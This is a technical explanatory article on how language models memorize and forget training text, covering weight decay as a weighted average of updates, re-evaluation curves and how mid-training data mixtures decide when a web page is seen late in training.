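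Researchers first measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. After they trained a GPT-2 XL model on 490 million tokens, its perplexity was about the same on text seen early in training as on text seen late. Replay lowered average perplexity from 304 to 281, which they took as indirect evidence that the model had been forgetting. But replay also adds training, which could lower perplexity by itself.

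Next they trained a smaller GPT-2 model on about 13 billion tokens from one general collection and then on about 49 billion from another. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving during the second stage, again with hardly any sign of forgetting. Liao and colleagues suspected that common words dominated the average, so they picked out entities, such as people and places, that were frequent in the first collection and rare in the second. They gave the model the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 it generated. The success rate dropped clearly when the data changed and recovered only slowly. Choosing names that were rare in the second collection exaggerates the forgetting that would occur in a shuffled run, but the test shows that a model can get worse at producing a name while its average loss on the same kind of text improves.

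### Passages that last with few copies

To explain why other text undoes the memorization of passages with many copies in Pythia models but hardly disturbs memorized passages with five or fewer, Eichin and colleagues broke down the effect of each part of an update on a passage's loss:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

An update's effect on a passage depends on the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss on that passage fastest. If the cosine is positive, the update helps the model predict the passage. If it is negative, the update undoes some of what the model had memorized, and if it is near zero, the update has almost no effect.

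When the model trained on the passage itself, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies and about 0.25 for those with few. For passages the model didn't memorize, it was about 0.18. The updates from memorized passages therefore led more directly towards reproducing them. When the model trained on other text, the cosine was negative for passages with many copies and close to zero for those with few.

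Weight decay also worked against the frequently repeated passages throughout training, while its effect on the rare ones fell towards zero in the second half. Weight decay and other text did most of their damage in the lower layers, nearest the input, where predictions of memorized passages are also most sensitive to changes. The damage was weaker in larger models, which may be why they forget less. In the largest models, weight decay slightly helped memorization on average.

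This does not show that rare passages are generally safe from being erased by other text, because Eichin and colleagues chose rare passages that the finished model could reproduce. A rare passage that had been erased would have been in the comparison group. The researchers' calculations also leave out the optimizer's running average of gradients, because the Pythia developers didn't publish it.

Eichin and colleagues also argue that much of the memorization happens very early in training, when most of the mechanisms for it form, and that later training mainly refines and maintains those mechanisms. The loss on frequently repeated passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages after 256 of the 143,000 training steps, and the loss on rare passages did so after 1,000. Scores on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around step 10,000, so memorization seems to develop alongside general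 language ability.

For rare passages, the early separation needs another explanation. In a shuffled run, a passage with five copies has less than a 4% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps and about a 30% chance in the first 10,000. The model was therefore predicting most of these passages unusually well before training on them. They may have been easy to predict from the start, which would leave less for the model to memorize later.

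Other experiments suggest that predictable text is easier to memorize. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts inserted sequences into the continued training of Pythia models. Later checkpoints memorized more of them word for word, in contrast to the facts that Chang and colleagues tested. But Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that later checkpoints had more trouble when the tokens were in random order. A model can use the grammar it has learned to store a sentence, but not to store scrambled words. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* also finds that memorization depends on the patterns in a text, not only on how recently the model saw it.

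Models can memorize text that has no structure, though. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of zeros and ones. Models that had already memorized many such sequences learned new ones with fewer repetitions, and larger models needed fewer repetitions than smaller ones. The evidence on size conflicts, however. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* reports that larger models may memorize text with weak patterns later than smaller ones do.

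### Erased or only out of reach

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, investigated why passages that a model seems to have lost can reappear at a later checkpoint. They followed passages that appeared only once, early in training, in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and in Amber, which has 7 billion. They left out any passage that a compression program could shrink by more than a fifth, because simple text is easy to continue. They gave each model 32 tokens, let it write the next 64, and counted how many token changes would turn its output into the original. Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of the Pythia run, the count went up and down for individual passages, but the average showed no trend.

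For some passages, the model's output needed more than 50 changes to match the original text at step 10,000, but fewer than 10 at a later checkpoint. Duan and colleagues made 200 copies of the step 10,000 model and added a small amount of random noise to every weight in each copy. The best copy came about as close to the original text as the model did at step 19,000. Drawing 200 random answers from the unchanged model didn't recover these passages, and adding noise didn't recover passages that the model hadn't memorized or had never been trained on. The researchers think the memory stays in the weights and later training acts on it like random noise, which can hide or reveal it.

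The noise experiment is good evidence that a passage can be missing from a model's answers and still be close to recovery. It is less clear that the model learned such a passage from a single reading. The two examples printed in the paper look like stock text: an automatic reply in Spanish from an Ubuntu chat channel and a blog's disclaimer. The filter for repeats looked for matches of at least 30 tokens, so slightly different versions could have stayed in the training data and refreshed the memory. Huang and colleagues found that word-for-word memorization takes a substantial number of repetitions. The flat average is also weak evidence of lasting memory, because the model had not memorized the vast majority of the passages to begin with.

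Fine-tuning experiments can distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge more cleanly, because researchers choose which facts the model learns. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it only on new people. The answers for the new people, such as hometowns and employers, overlapped with those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly came back as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model never read set A again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

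Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject:

key = √α · (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) · (part unique to this fact)

Because all the keys share a part, training on the new facts shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. These representations keep their positions relative to one another, but the shift makes the answers common among the new facts more likely, so the model stops giving the answers from set A. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes it worse at predicting them, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes to the representations of individual facts keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting loss.

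When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared push in a trained model, the collapse disappeared. When the new answers overlapped both old sets, there was a slow decline instead of a collapse. A shuffled pretraining run is more like that second case, because no group of answers dominates its batches for long. A collapse seems more likely at the start of mid-training or post-training, when the kind of text changes. A model might then fail to give the bridge's opening year for a while, even though it hasn't lost that fact.

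Fast relearning is another sign of a hidden trace, as it was in the early networks that French reviewed. It matters when a page's facts come up again later in the run, because the model would have less to learn from the later page. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that learned German, switched to another language and then returned to German. The model reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than models with no earlier German, and 13% fewer than a model that had started with a third language, so the advantage came from German in particular. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) finds a similar advantage for individual facts, even after adjusting for what the model could still recall.

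A model can relearn forgotten rules faster than a new model learns them, but longer fine-tuning can remove this advantage. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a model learned an artificial language with several levels of rules and then trained on data that lacked some of them. It soon stopped using the missing rules, but for a while it could relearn most of them much faster than a model starting from random weights could learn them. After longer fine-tuning, it kept this advantage only at the top level, and it relearned some of the lower-level rules more slowly than a new model.

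## Why later updates usually count for more

Some of a page's effect fades regardless of what later pages contain. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The learning rate and the weight decay determine what share of an old update survives this shrinking, so that share can be calculated. The calculation explains part of late text's advantage, though with some common schedules it gives earlier text the advantage instead.

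### The finished weights as an average

At step *t*, AdamW changes each weight *w* like this:

wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) · wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ · uₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and uₜ is the update's direction, which AdamW computes by dividing a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. The first term shrinks the old weight and the second adds the new update. Bergsma and colleagues report in *Straight to Zero* that developers typically set λ to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each step shrinks the weights by 0.003%.

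Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this rule is a moving average. If αₜ stands for ηₜλ and xₜ for −uₜ/λ, it becomes

wₜ = (1 − αₜ) · wₜ₋₁ + αₜ · xₜ

Each new weight is mostly the old weight, plus a small share of the latest update. Writing out the first three steps shows what happens to older updates:

w₃ = (1 − α₃)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₁) · w₀ + (1 − α₃)(1 − α₂) · α₁x₁ + (1 − α₃) · α₂x₂ + α₃x₃

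The first update enters with the share α₁, and then steps 2 and 3 each shrink it. The same pattern holds for a run of any length, so the coefficient of update *i* in the finished weights is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), with one factor for every later step *j*

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues worked out this form for learning rates that change during the run. The coefficients of the random starting weights and all the updates add up to 1, so the finished model is a weighted average of its starting point and every update.

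The algebra is exact for a given sequence of updates, but AdamW computes each update from weights that earlier updates produced. An update can therefore affect later ones even after its own coefficient has shrunk to nearly zero.

### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, a peak learning rate (η) of 0.0003, a weight decay (λ) of 0.1 and no warm-up. If the learning rate stays constant, every later step shrinks an old update by 0.003%. The timescale, 1/(ηλ), is roughly how many recent updates the average covers. Here it is 33,333 steps, about a third of the run. An update that is one timescale old has 37% of the newest update's coefficient. An update made 10% of the way through the run has 90,000 steps after it, and (1 − 0.00003)^90,000 is 0.067, so its coefficient is about 7% of the newest update's.

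Lowering the learning rate changes this in two ways. Late updates are smaller when they enter, and late steps also shrink the older updates less. With linear decay to zero, and with *t* as the fraction of the run completed, the coefficient is proportional to

(1 − t) · e^(−1.5(1 − t)²)

An update's coefficient is the learning rate at that point, as a share of the peak learning rate, multiplied by the fraction of the update that survives later shrinking. The coefficient is highest 42% of the way through the run and falls to zero at the end, when the learning rate reaches zero. An update 10% of the way through has 76% of the maximum coefficient, while one 90% of the way through has only 28%.

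For linear decay, the coefficients peak at a fraction 1 − √τ of the way through the run, where τ is the timescale at the highest learning rate divided by the length of the run. A run four times as long with the same settings has a τ of one-twelfth, which moves the peak to 71%. If the timescale is at least as long as the run, the first updates have the largest coefficients.

Real pretraining runs can cover many timescales. The smaller Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million steps. In a run of that length with the same learning rates, a cosine schedule and a weight decay of 0.1, shrinking would leave about 0.4% of an update from the halfway point, where the footbridge page fell. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that shrinking removed practically everything that the first 40% of training contributed directly to OLMo-7B. For Llama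 3 405B, it estimates the same for the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

In the shorter example, however, averaging alone would make a page at 10% of the run count almost three times as much as one at 90%. That is hard to reconcile with the results from the Hubble models, which had memorized text when it appeared in the last quarter of training but not when the same text appeared in the first quarter.

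### Why old updates lose their use

To find out how much forgetting comes from shrinking, Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Over the next 2.5 billion tokens, they mixed in questions from standard tests, some as many as 144 times. They then continued training on ordinary text at four settings of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the model lose its advantage on the repeated questions faster. But at every setting, the model lost this advantage faster than shrinking alone would imply, and it also forgot in a run without weight decay.

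The researchers saw rapid forgetting in OLMo-7B too. They added test questions to its data partway through pretraining, four copies of each, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of that gain. At the peak learning rate and weight decay of the 100,000-step example, weight decay would shrink an update by only 53% in that many steps.

How much the model forgot also depended on the later text. In the small model, the advantage in accuracy disappeared after about 12.5 billion tokens of new text. When Bordt and colleagues instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting levelled off and the model kept some of its advantage in loss.

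Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, propose an explanation. Each update changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on its batch, given the weights at that moment. Later training changes the weights further, and the direction that lowers that batch's loss may change too. The old update is still part of the average, but it may no longer lower the loss on its own batch and may even raise it.

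They work through a simplified case with a single weight, plain gradient descent and a bowl-shaped loss:

loss on batch *i* = ½h · (R + (cᵢrᵢ − 1) · θᵢ)²

Here h is the steepness of the bowl, R is the contribution of all the other updates, and θᵢ is the batch's lowest point as seen from the finished weight. rᵢ measures how θᵢ compares with the lowest point the update moved toward at the time. If the two are the same, rᵢ is 1 and, leaving R aside, a larger coefficient brings the loss closer to zero. If rᵢ is zero, the update does nothing for its batch, however large its coefficient. If rᵢ is negative, the update pushes the weight the wrong way.

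In this simplified case, the lowest points of the loss surface drift at a speed that depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surface. The earlier a document appears in training, the more drift happens after it.

The best evidence for drift comes from two models with 3.9 billion weights. Bergsma and colleagues trained both on the same data with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so the coefficients were identical. One model started from random weights, and the other from a model already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The coefficients closely matched how well the finished pretrained model predicted each batch, but for the model that started from random weights, they matched only near the end of the run. A model that starts from random weights changes much more during the run, so its early updates are less useful to the finished model.

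### Predicting the re-evaluation curve

These comparisons use the re-evaluation curve, which gives the finished model's loss on the batch from each training step. An ordinary training curve records the loss on each batch when the model first processes it, so it mostly shows the model improving. Because the batches are random samples of one mixture, the re-evaluation curve would be flat if the model had retained them all equally well, and a dip marks the text it retained best. The two curves can move in opposite directions. In a 610-million-parameter model whose learning rate dropped sharply at 70% of the run, the ordinary loss kept falling to the end, but the re-evaluation curve rose after the drop.

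Measuring the curve requires a finished model, so Bergsma and colleagues looked for a way to predict its shape from the training settings:

predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^0.5 · t^m

A value of 1 means the model has no advantage on that batch. The coefficient c(t) comes from the weighted average, scaled to a standard range. The term t^m represents drift and rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. A larger *m* means early updates lose more of their usefulness. The simplified case gives a reason to expect a drift term, but Bergsma and colleagues chose a power of *t* because it fitted their measurements. They fixed the other exponent at 0.5 because changing it made little difference.

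The table applies this to the 100,000-step example. The value *m* = 2 is only an illustration.

| Point in the run | Constant rate: coefficient, as a share of the last one | Linear decay: coefficient, as a share of the largest | Linear decay: predicted dip, as a share of the deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 76% | 2% |
| 25% | 11% | 92% | 13% |
| 42% | 18% | 100% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 65% | 96% |
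| 82% | 58% | 49% | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 28% | 91% |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Drift moves the low point from 42% of the run to about 82%. A page at 10% has a much larger coefficient than one at 90%, but the model keeps almost none of the earlier page's advantage. The low point would be at 72% with *m* = 1 and at 89% with *m* = 4. In all these cases the final steps have very little lasting effect, so the best position for a page is late in the run but some way before the end.

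Bergsma and colleagues measured about 600 curves in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They fitted a formula for *m* on the smallest models only and used it to predict curves for larger ones. The correlation between predicted and measured curves was 96.6% at the smallest size and 97.5% to 98.7% at four larger sizes, up to 3.3 billion weights.

Using a single fixed value of *m* for all runs already gave a correlation of 84%, which makes the formula's correlation of near 98% less impressive. Correlation also measures only the shape of the curve, so the formula could match a deep dip and a shallow one equally well. At 3.3 billion weights, the test used at most three runs. For models trained with cosine schedules, the formula fitted to linear schedules gave a correlation of 94.2%, and refitting it raised that to 97.8%.

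Another test supports the idea that the coefficient and the fraction of the run are enough. Two models with 610 million weights were trained with different learning rates for most of the run and identical ones for the last fifth. In the first run, the rate stayed constant until the final decay. In the second, it repeatedly fell to zero and rose again before that decay. The two curves soon matched in the last fifth. Earlier in the second run, the curve returned to its no-advantage level wherever the learning rate reached zero. A page seen at one of those points would have almost no lasting effect, even if the model retained the pages before and after it better.

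### What moves the low point

The timescale, as a share of the run, has the strongest effect on the shape of the curve. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately, settings with the same timescale produced nearly the same curve. A longer timescale moves the low point earlier and spreads the advantage over more of the run. A shorter one makes the dip narrower and deeper, while the total advantage across all batches stays about the same. The settings can therefore change which pages a model retains best without making it retain more text overall.

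The number of training tokens per weight matters less for the shape than the timescale does. On the models with 610 million weights, a formula for *m* that used only the timescale reached a correlation of 97.7%, compared with 90.6% for one that used only tokens per weight. As tokens per weight rose from 20 to 1,280, the low point moved slightly later and the dip became shallower, so a model trained on a lot of text for its size keeps less of an advantage on any of it. This agrees with the dilution in the Hubble models.

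In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the dips were deeper and came earlier when there were more experts. Each expert processes only part of the text, so it behaves like part of a model trained on fewer tokens per weight.

AdamW also keeps running averages of gradients over a shorter period, but these hardly affected the curve. Its shape stayed almost the same even with the average that sets the update's direction switched off. With the timescale held fixed, batches of up to about 2,000 sequences gave similar curves, but batches of 8,064 gave a clearly different one. Any one page has less influence on the update in such large batches.

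### Where the prediction may not hold

Without weight decay, an update never shrinks, and its coefficient follows the learning rate. In the 100,000-step example with linear learning-rate decay, removing weight decay would move the predicted low point only from 82% to 80% if *m* stayed at 2. Drift and the falling learning rate account for nearly all of the low point's position. Weight decay would matter much more in a run that covers many timescales.

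Some newer optimizers change the shrinking itself. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, by Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), describes an optimizer whose memory lengthens as training goes on, and reports that scheduling weight decay in this way significantly improves results on its own. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lowers the weight decay along with the learning rate, so the shrinking at each step depends on the square of the learning rate. In the linear-decay example, this would move the largest coefficient from 42% of the way through the run to about 31%.

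The weighted average also applies to Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of weights at once, if it uses the same kind of weight decay. But the fitted values of *m* come from AdamW, and Muon may memorize differently. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports an experiment with a mixture of clean and scrambled text in which Muon began to memorize the scrambled part much earlier than AdamW and plain gradient descent did. Muon ended with higher accuracy on the scrambled text and lower accuracy on the clean text.

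Another limit is that Bergsma and colleagues tested no model above 3.9 billion weights, and many current models are far larger. They also measured loss and did not check whether the models could reproduce text word for word. They smoothed the curves, typically over 100 steps, so the curves show averages over a great many pages.

The curve describes text that appears once, and repeated text can behave differently. Bordt and colleagues scattered copies of test questions at random through training and compared questions by the average position of their copies. Questions whose copies came early on average had the weakest effect, as expected, but those with copies spread evenly over the run had the strongest effect, ahead of those whose copies came late on average. In the Hubble models, by contrast, text in the last quarter of training left a stronger trace than the same text spread throughout.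 The two experiments are not closely comparable, because random scattering rarely puts all of a question's copies near the end.

Bergsma and colleagues point out that their curves also conflict with results from a 2024 method for estimating the influence of training text, which showed a strong effect during warm-up.

### Why some forgetting helps

A developer could in principle make the re-evaluation curve flat by choosing a learning-rate schedule that gives early updates coefficients large enough to make up for drift. With *m* = 2, an update at 10% of the run would need a coefficient 10,000 times as large as the last update's. Bergsma and colleagues note that the learning rate would have to fall very steeply, and that such schedules have performed worse than gradual ones in earlier studies.

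Forgetting helps partly because the random starting weights contain nothing useful and the first updates are poor, since they correct a model that can barely predict text. In the 100,000-step example, 22% of the random starting weights would still be in the average after linear decay to zero. But forgetting too fast is also harmful, because averaging over many updates removes the noise of individual batches. The best timescale is long enough to remove this noise but short enough to drop updates that are no longer useful.

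Wang and Aitchison found that as a dataset grew, the best timescale still covered about the same share of it. They tested image classifiers and a small language model trained on its text about four times. Bergsma and colleagues cite their group's finding that, for language models trained on their text once, the best share falls as the number of tokens per weight rises. A longer run should then forget a larger part of its training text. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, tested AdamW and three other optimizers on runs of different lengths. The best weight decay for all four followed the square-root rule that Bergsma's group had predicted for AdamW.

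The benefit of forgetting can take a long time to appear. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and applied strong weight decay only during the first 44% of the run. By the formula for the coefficients, this would reduce the direct contribution of the first tenth of training to less than a millionth of its original size in most of the weights. When the weight decay stopped, the model's loss on new text was 0.26 higher than the loss of a model trained without weight decay. It caught up 73% of the way through the run and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower.

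In models of three sizes, applying weight decay for a tenth of the run lowered the final loss if it came at the very beginning but raised it if it started 60% of the way through.

Arefin and colleagues attribute most of the delayed gain to the size of the weights. Muon's updates are roughly the same size whatever the weights are, so each step changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. Early weight decay left the weights smaller for the rest of the run. To test this explanation, the researchers held the size of the weights fixed in a smaller model and copied only the proportional step sizes from the earlier runs. This produced a similar gain, most of which came from steps after the weight decay had ended. They don't know why those step sizes work better. The coefficients don't capture this effect because they measure how much of each update survives, not how far it moved the model when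 it was applied.

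## What goes into the final stage and how a web page gets there

Developers can choose which text comes late in training, though they can't easily make a model retain every batch equally well. The final stage can take up less than 2% of the training tokens or about a third of them. In one recent recipe, only 2% of that stage was original web text.

### How the practice began

Some developers may have used a separate final phase before 2024 without saying so. According to *Zamba* (2024), *MiniCPM* (2024) gave the first open and detailed account of such a phase, for two small models with 1.2 and 2.4 billion weights. Their developers trained on about 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text at a constant learning rate. Over the final 100 billion tokens or so, they halved the rate every 20 billion and mixed in example conversations, programming problems and school textbooks.

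They gave two reasons for saving this text for the final stage. It resembles what users ask of a model, so they wanted to introduce it before fine-tuning. The collection was also small, so spreading it over a run with no fixed length would have meant repeating it again and again, which could do harm.

Meta described a similar final phase a few months later in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It lowered the learning rate to zero while raising the share of very high-quality sources, after finding that small amounts of good code and mathematics could improve test scores. The report gives the length of this phase as 40 million tokens, which is less than three batches of 16 million. This may be a misprint for 40 billion, the amount Meta used in its annealing experiments. Earlier in the run, Meta also cut back text that it had come to consider poor and added newer web pages to extend the model's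 knowledge to a later date.

The Allen Institute published the full contents of such a stage in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). It called the stage mid-training, a name it took from two 2024 publications, one of them by OpenAI. The stage used 5–10% of the training computation. Its web text came from the 7% of pages that one classifier scored highest, and the rest included academic papers, Wikipedia, questions and answers, and 10.7 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics. The developers drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from this pool. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), mathematics made up about a fifth of the smallest sample. The largest sample contained the whole mathematics collection four times.

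Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "mid-training" still has no standard definition. They use it for a stage that keeps some general text in the mixture, and they call a stage with no general text continued pretraining.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Three recent reports give enough detail to compare the mixtures. They are the Olmo 3 report; *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model Soofi S; and *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pair of models called Loopie. The table groups their categories, and the shares of the run exclude post-training.

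| | Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) | Soofi S | Loopie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the stage | 100 billion | 6.58 trillion | 1.26 trillion |
| Share of the run | 1.6% | 25% | 30–36% |
| English web pages, original or rewritten | 27.5% | 36.4% | 19.6% |
| Mathematics | 19% | 5% | 10% |
| Code | 20% | 16% | 21% |
| Questions, instructions and worked reasoning | 28% | 20% | 50% |
| Academic and reference text | 5% | 6% | – |
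| German text | – | 15% | – |

The share of original web pages falls in all three. They made up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but language models wrote or rewrote more than half of the tokens used in mid-training. Loopie's final mixture contains almost nine times as much rewritten web text as original web text. That mixture's share of the full training run is uncertain because Loopie's report gives the length of the first stage as 3 trillion tokens in one place and 2.28 trillion in another.

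Gao and colleagues call Loopie's final stage annealing, although they kept the learning rate constant so that the best text would move the weights as far as earlier text had. They then trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions, reasoning, code and similar material, which is more than the final stage itself contained.

Soofi S has the same architecture as one of NVIDIA's models, but a very different final stage. NVIDIA switches to a higher-quality mixture near the end of pretraining, and it has been switching earlier. The switch came 94% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), at 80% in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and at about 75% in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ultra's switch reduced text from web crawls from about 49% of the mixture to 38%.

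Other recipes use more technical text. The last 5% of the 805-billion-token run in *Think Twice* (2026) consisted of technical prose, formal proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the mid-training mixture was 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics and 15% general knowledge. The remaining 10% was text kept from pretraining to preserve what the model had already learned. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also describes reusing pretraining text, whose share fell from 13% to 9% over three mid-training stages.

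Some reports describe the schedule more exactly than the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a learning rate that stayed constant for the first 28 trillion tokens, fell tenfold by 40 trillion, and then held at that low level until the run ended at 45 trillion. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes two mid-training phases that added synthetic text and examples of reasoning. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases of model weights come with little more than a total token count. Nobody outside the company can say what the final stage contained for those models.

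### From the crawl to the final mixture

A crawler has to find a page before the page can appear late in training. Olmo 3's main web collection ends in December 2024, so a footbridge page that went online in 2025 was too late for pretraining. Its only other way into the training data was through the Allen Institute's own crawler, which until June 2025 visited scientific, educational and general websites from hand-made lists of valuable sites. Ettinger and colleagues used the results in mid-training. The crawler obeys sites' instructions to crawlers and doesn't bypass paywalls.

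Developers then filter the pages and remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, exact copies were 67% of the web pages that had passed the first filters. After removing them, Ettinger and colleagues grouped near-identical pages, such as copies on different sites with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled page from each group. If another site copies the historian's page, the copy may survive instead of the original. In a third pass, they removed repeats of passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, but kept at least one occurrence of each. Meta went further and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. This also removed some good text that many pages shared, but test results still improved.

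Ettinger and colleagues note that pages with many copies tend to be somewhat better than average, but they discarded that information and relied on a classifier, a small program that scores each page. They trained it with plain-language explanations from a question forum and conversations with chatbots as good examples, and a sample of web pages as bad ones. A page that answers a question with an explanation would therefore probably score better than a bare list of dates.

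Other developers define quality differently. One of Meta's classifiers estimated whether Wikipedia would cite a page, and another predicted how an earlier Llama model would judge it. The scores in the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) favour text rich in reasoning over text rich in knowledge. The footbridge page names its sources, so it could score well on Meta's Wikipedia classifier, but it could score badly on Nanbeige's measure.

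A page with a high score may still be left out. Only the top 10% of pages were eligible for the ordinary web part of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. That left 965 million pages, and the mixture used 18.3 million of them, so an eligible page had about a 2% chance of getting in. For the crawl of listed sites, Ettinger and colleagues kept only the top 2.83% of pages by score, but then used nearly all of them. A page that passed the cutoff on a listed site was therefore about 50 times as likely to reach the final mixture as one that passed the cutoff elsewhere.

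A page's content can also reach the final stage without the page itself being included. For Olmo 3's mid-training, language models turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and rewrote mathematical web pages. If the footbridge's opening year is in Wikipedia, that year could reach the final stage as the answer to a question, without any of the historian's wording.

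Translation works similarly. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated a curated English collection into 725 billion tokens of German, and Droste and colleagues used a German version of that collection in Soofi S's final stage. Kraus and colleagues translated longer pages in pieces, giving the translation model the end of the previous piece as context. To check the whole collection with little compute, they used a program that processes only the German text. It can detect the wrong language or endless repetition, but not a translation error that changes a fact, such as the year a bridge opened.

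Developers also test whole collections before including them. In a typical test, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens from a candidate collection and 5 billion from the web, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion web tokens. They considered 25 mathematics collections and kept five. Meta lowered the learning rate of a half-trained model to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the collection it was testing. Because developers use these tests to find text that raises benchmark scores, a collection of local histories would be unlikely to pass, however accurate it was.

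Some filters apply only to the final stage, or apply differently there. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked test questions on mid-training because earlier work suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of annealing text. Their strong filter rejected any document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. In another version, they ran a classifier on the rejected annealing documents and restored those it classified as harmless. A harmless biology page with two of those terms could then appear in the final stage but not in pretraining.

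### How a score can decide a page's stage

NVIDIA sorts the web into quality tiers and publishes the results, so several developers use the same scores. In the 15-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the first 9 trillion tokens included web pages from the medium, medium-high and high tiers. The web pages in the last 6 trillion came only from the high tier.

Droste and colleagues used these tiers for Soofi S and were stricter. They left out the medium tier altogether. When annealing began, they dropped the remaining lower-tier pages and kept only the high tier and rewritten versions of its pages. An English web page's tier therefore decided how it could appear:

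| Tier of the page | First 20 trillion tokens | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | no | no |
| Medium-high | yes | no |
| High | yes, often repeated | yes |

If two pages had almost the same score but fell on opposite sides of the line between the top two tiers, the lower-scoring page would appear only before the last quarter of training, while the higher-scoring one could appear both early and late. Droste and colleagues repeated the best sources two to six times in the first phase, then usually included them once more during annealing or replaced them with newer text.

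High-scoring pages also get more weight in Olmo 3's pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues divided the web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels, then set how often to repeat each of the 480 groups. In an example they give, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. They gave science and software topics extra weight in pretraining, but not when they drew web pages for mid-training. The topic of a local history page would thus have put it at a disadvantage in pretraining, but not in the ordinary web part of mid-training.

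### When a page's position is left to chance

Suppose a developer shuffles all the text uniformly and trains on it once. A page with one copy then has a 10% chance of falling in the last tenth of training. If it has *n* copies, each placed independently, the chance that at least one falls there is

chance = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Each copy has a 0.9 probability of missing the last tenth, so the probability that all *n* copies miss it is 0.9ⁿ. If the developer instead keeps one copy and goes through the whole dataset *n* times, reshuffling between passes, its appearances are spread more evenly. With ten passes, one of them is certain to fall in the last tenth.

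| Appearances | Copies placed independently | One copy in each full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% |

Seven independent copies are enough for a better-than-even chance of a late appearance, and thirty would almost guarantee one. But if someone posted the footbridge page on thirty sites, the developer would probably remove 29 of the copies as duplicates, which brings the chance back to 10%. Thirty accounts in different words would not be removed as duplicates, but each would be a separate page with its own score. They would give the facts thirty chances of a late position without improving the chance for the historian's own sentences.

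Staged mixtures also change the calculation, because the last tenth of training is no longer a random sample of the whole. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a mild case in which the last 10% of training was 30% high-quality data and 70% web text in the same proportions as before. If the earlier part contained only this ordinary web text, one copy of an ordinary page had a 7% chance of falling in the last tenth. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one fell there was 53%.

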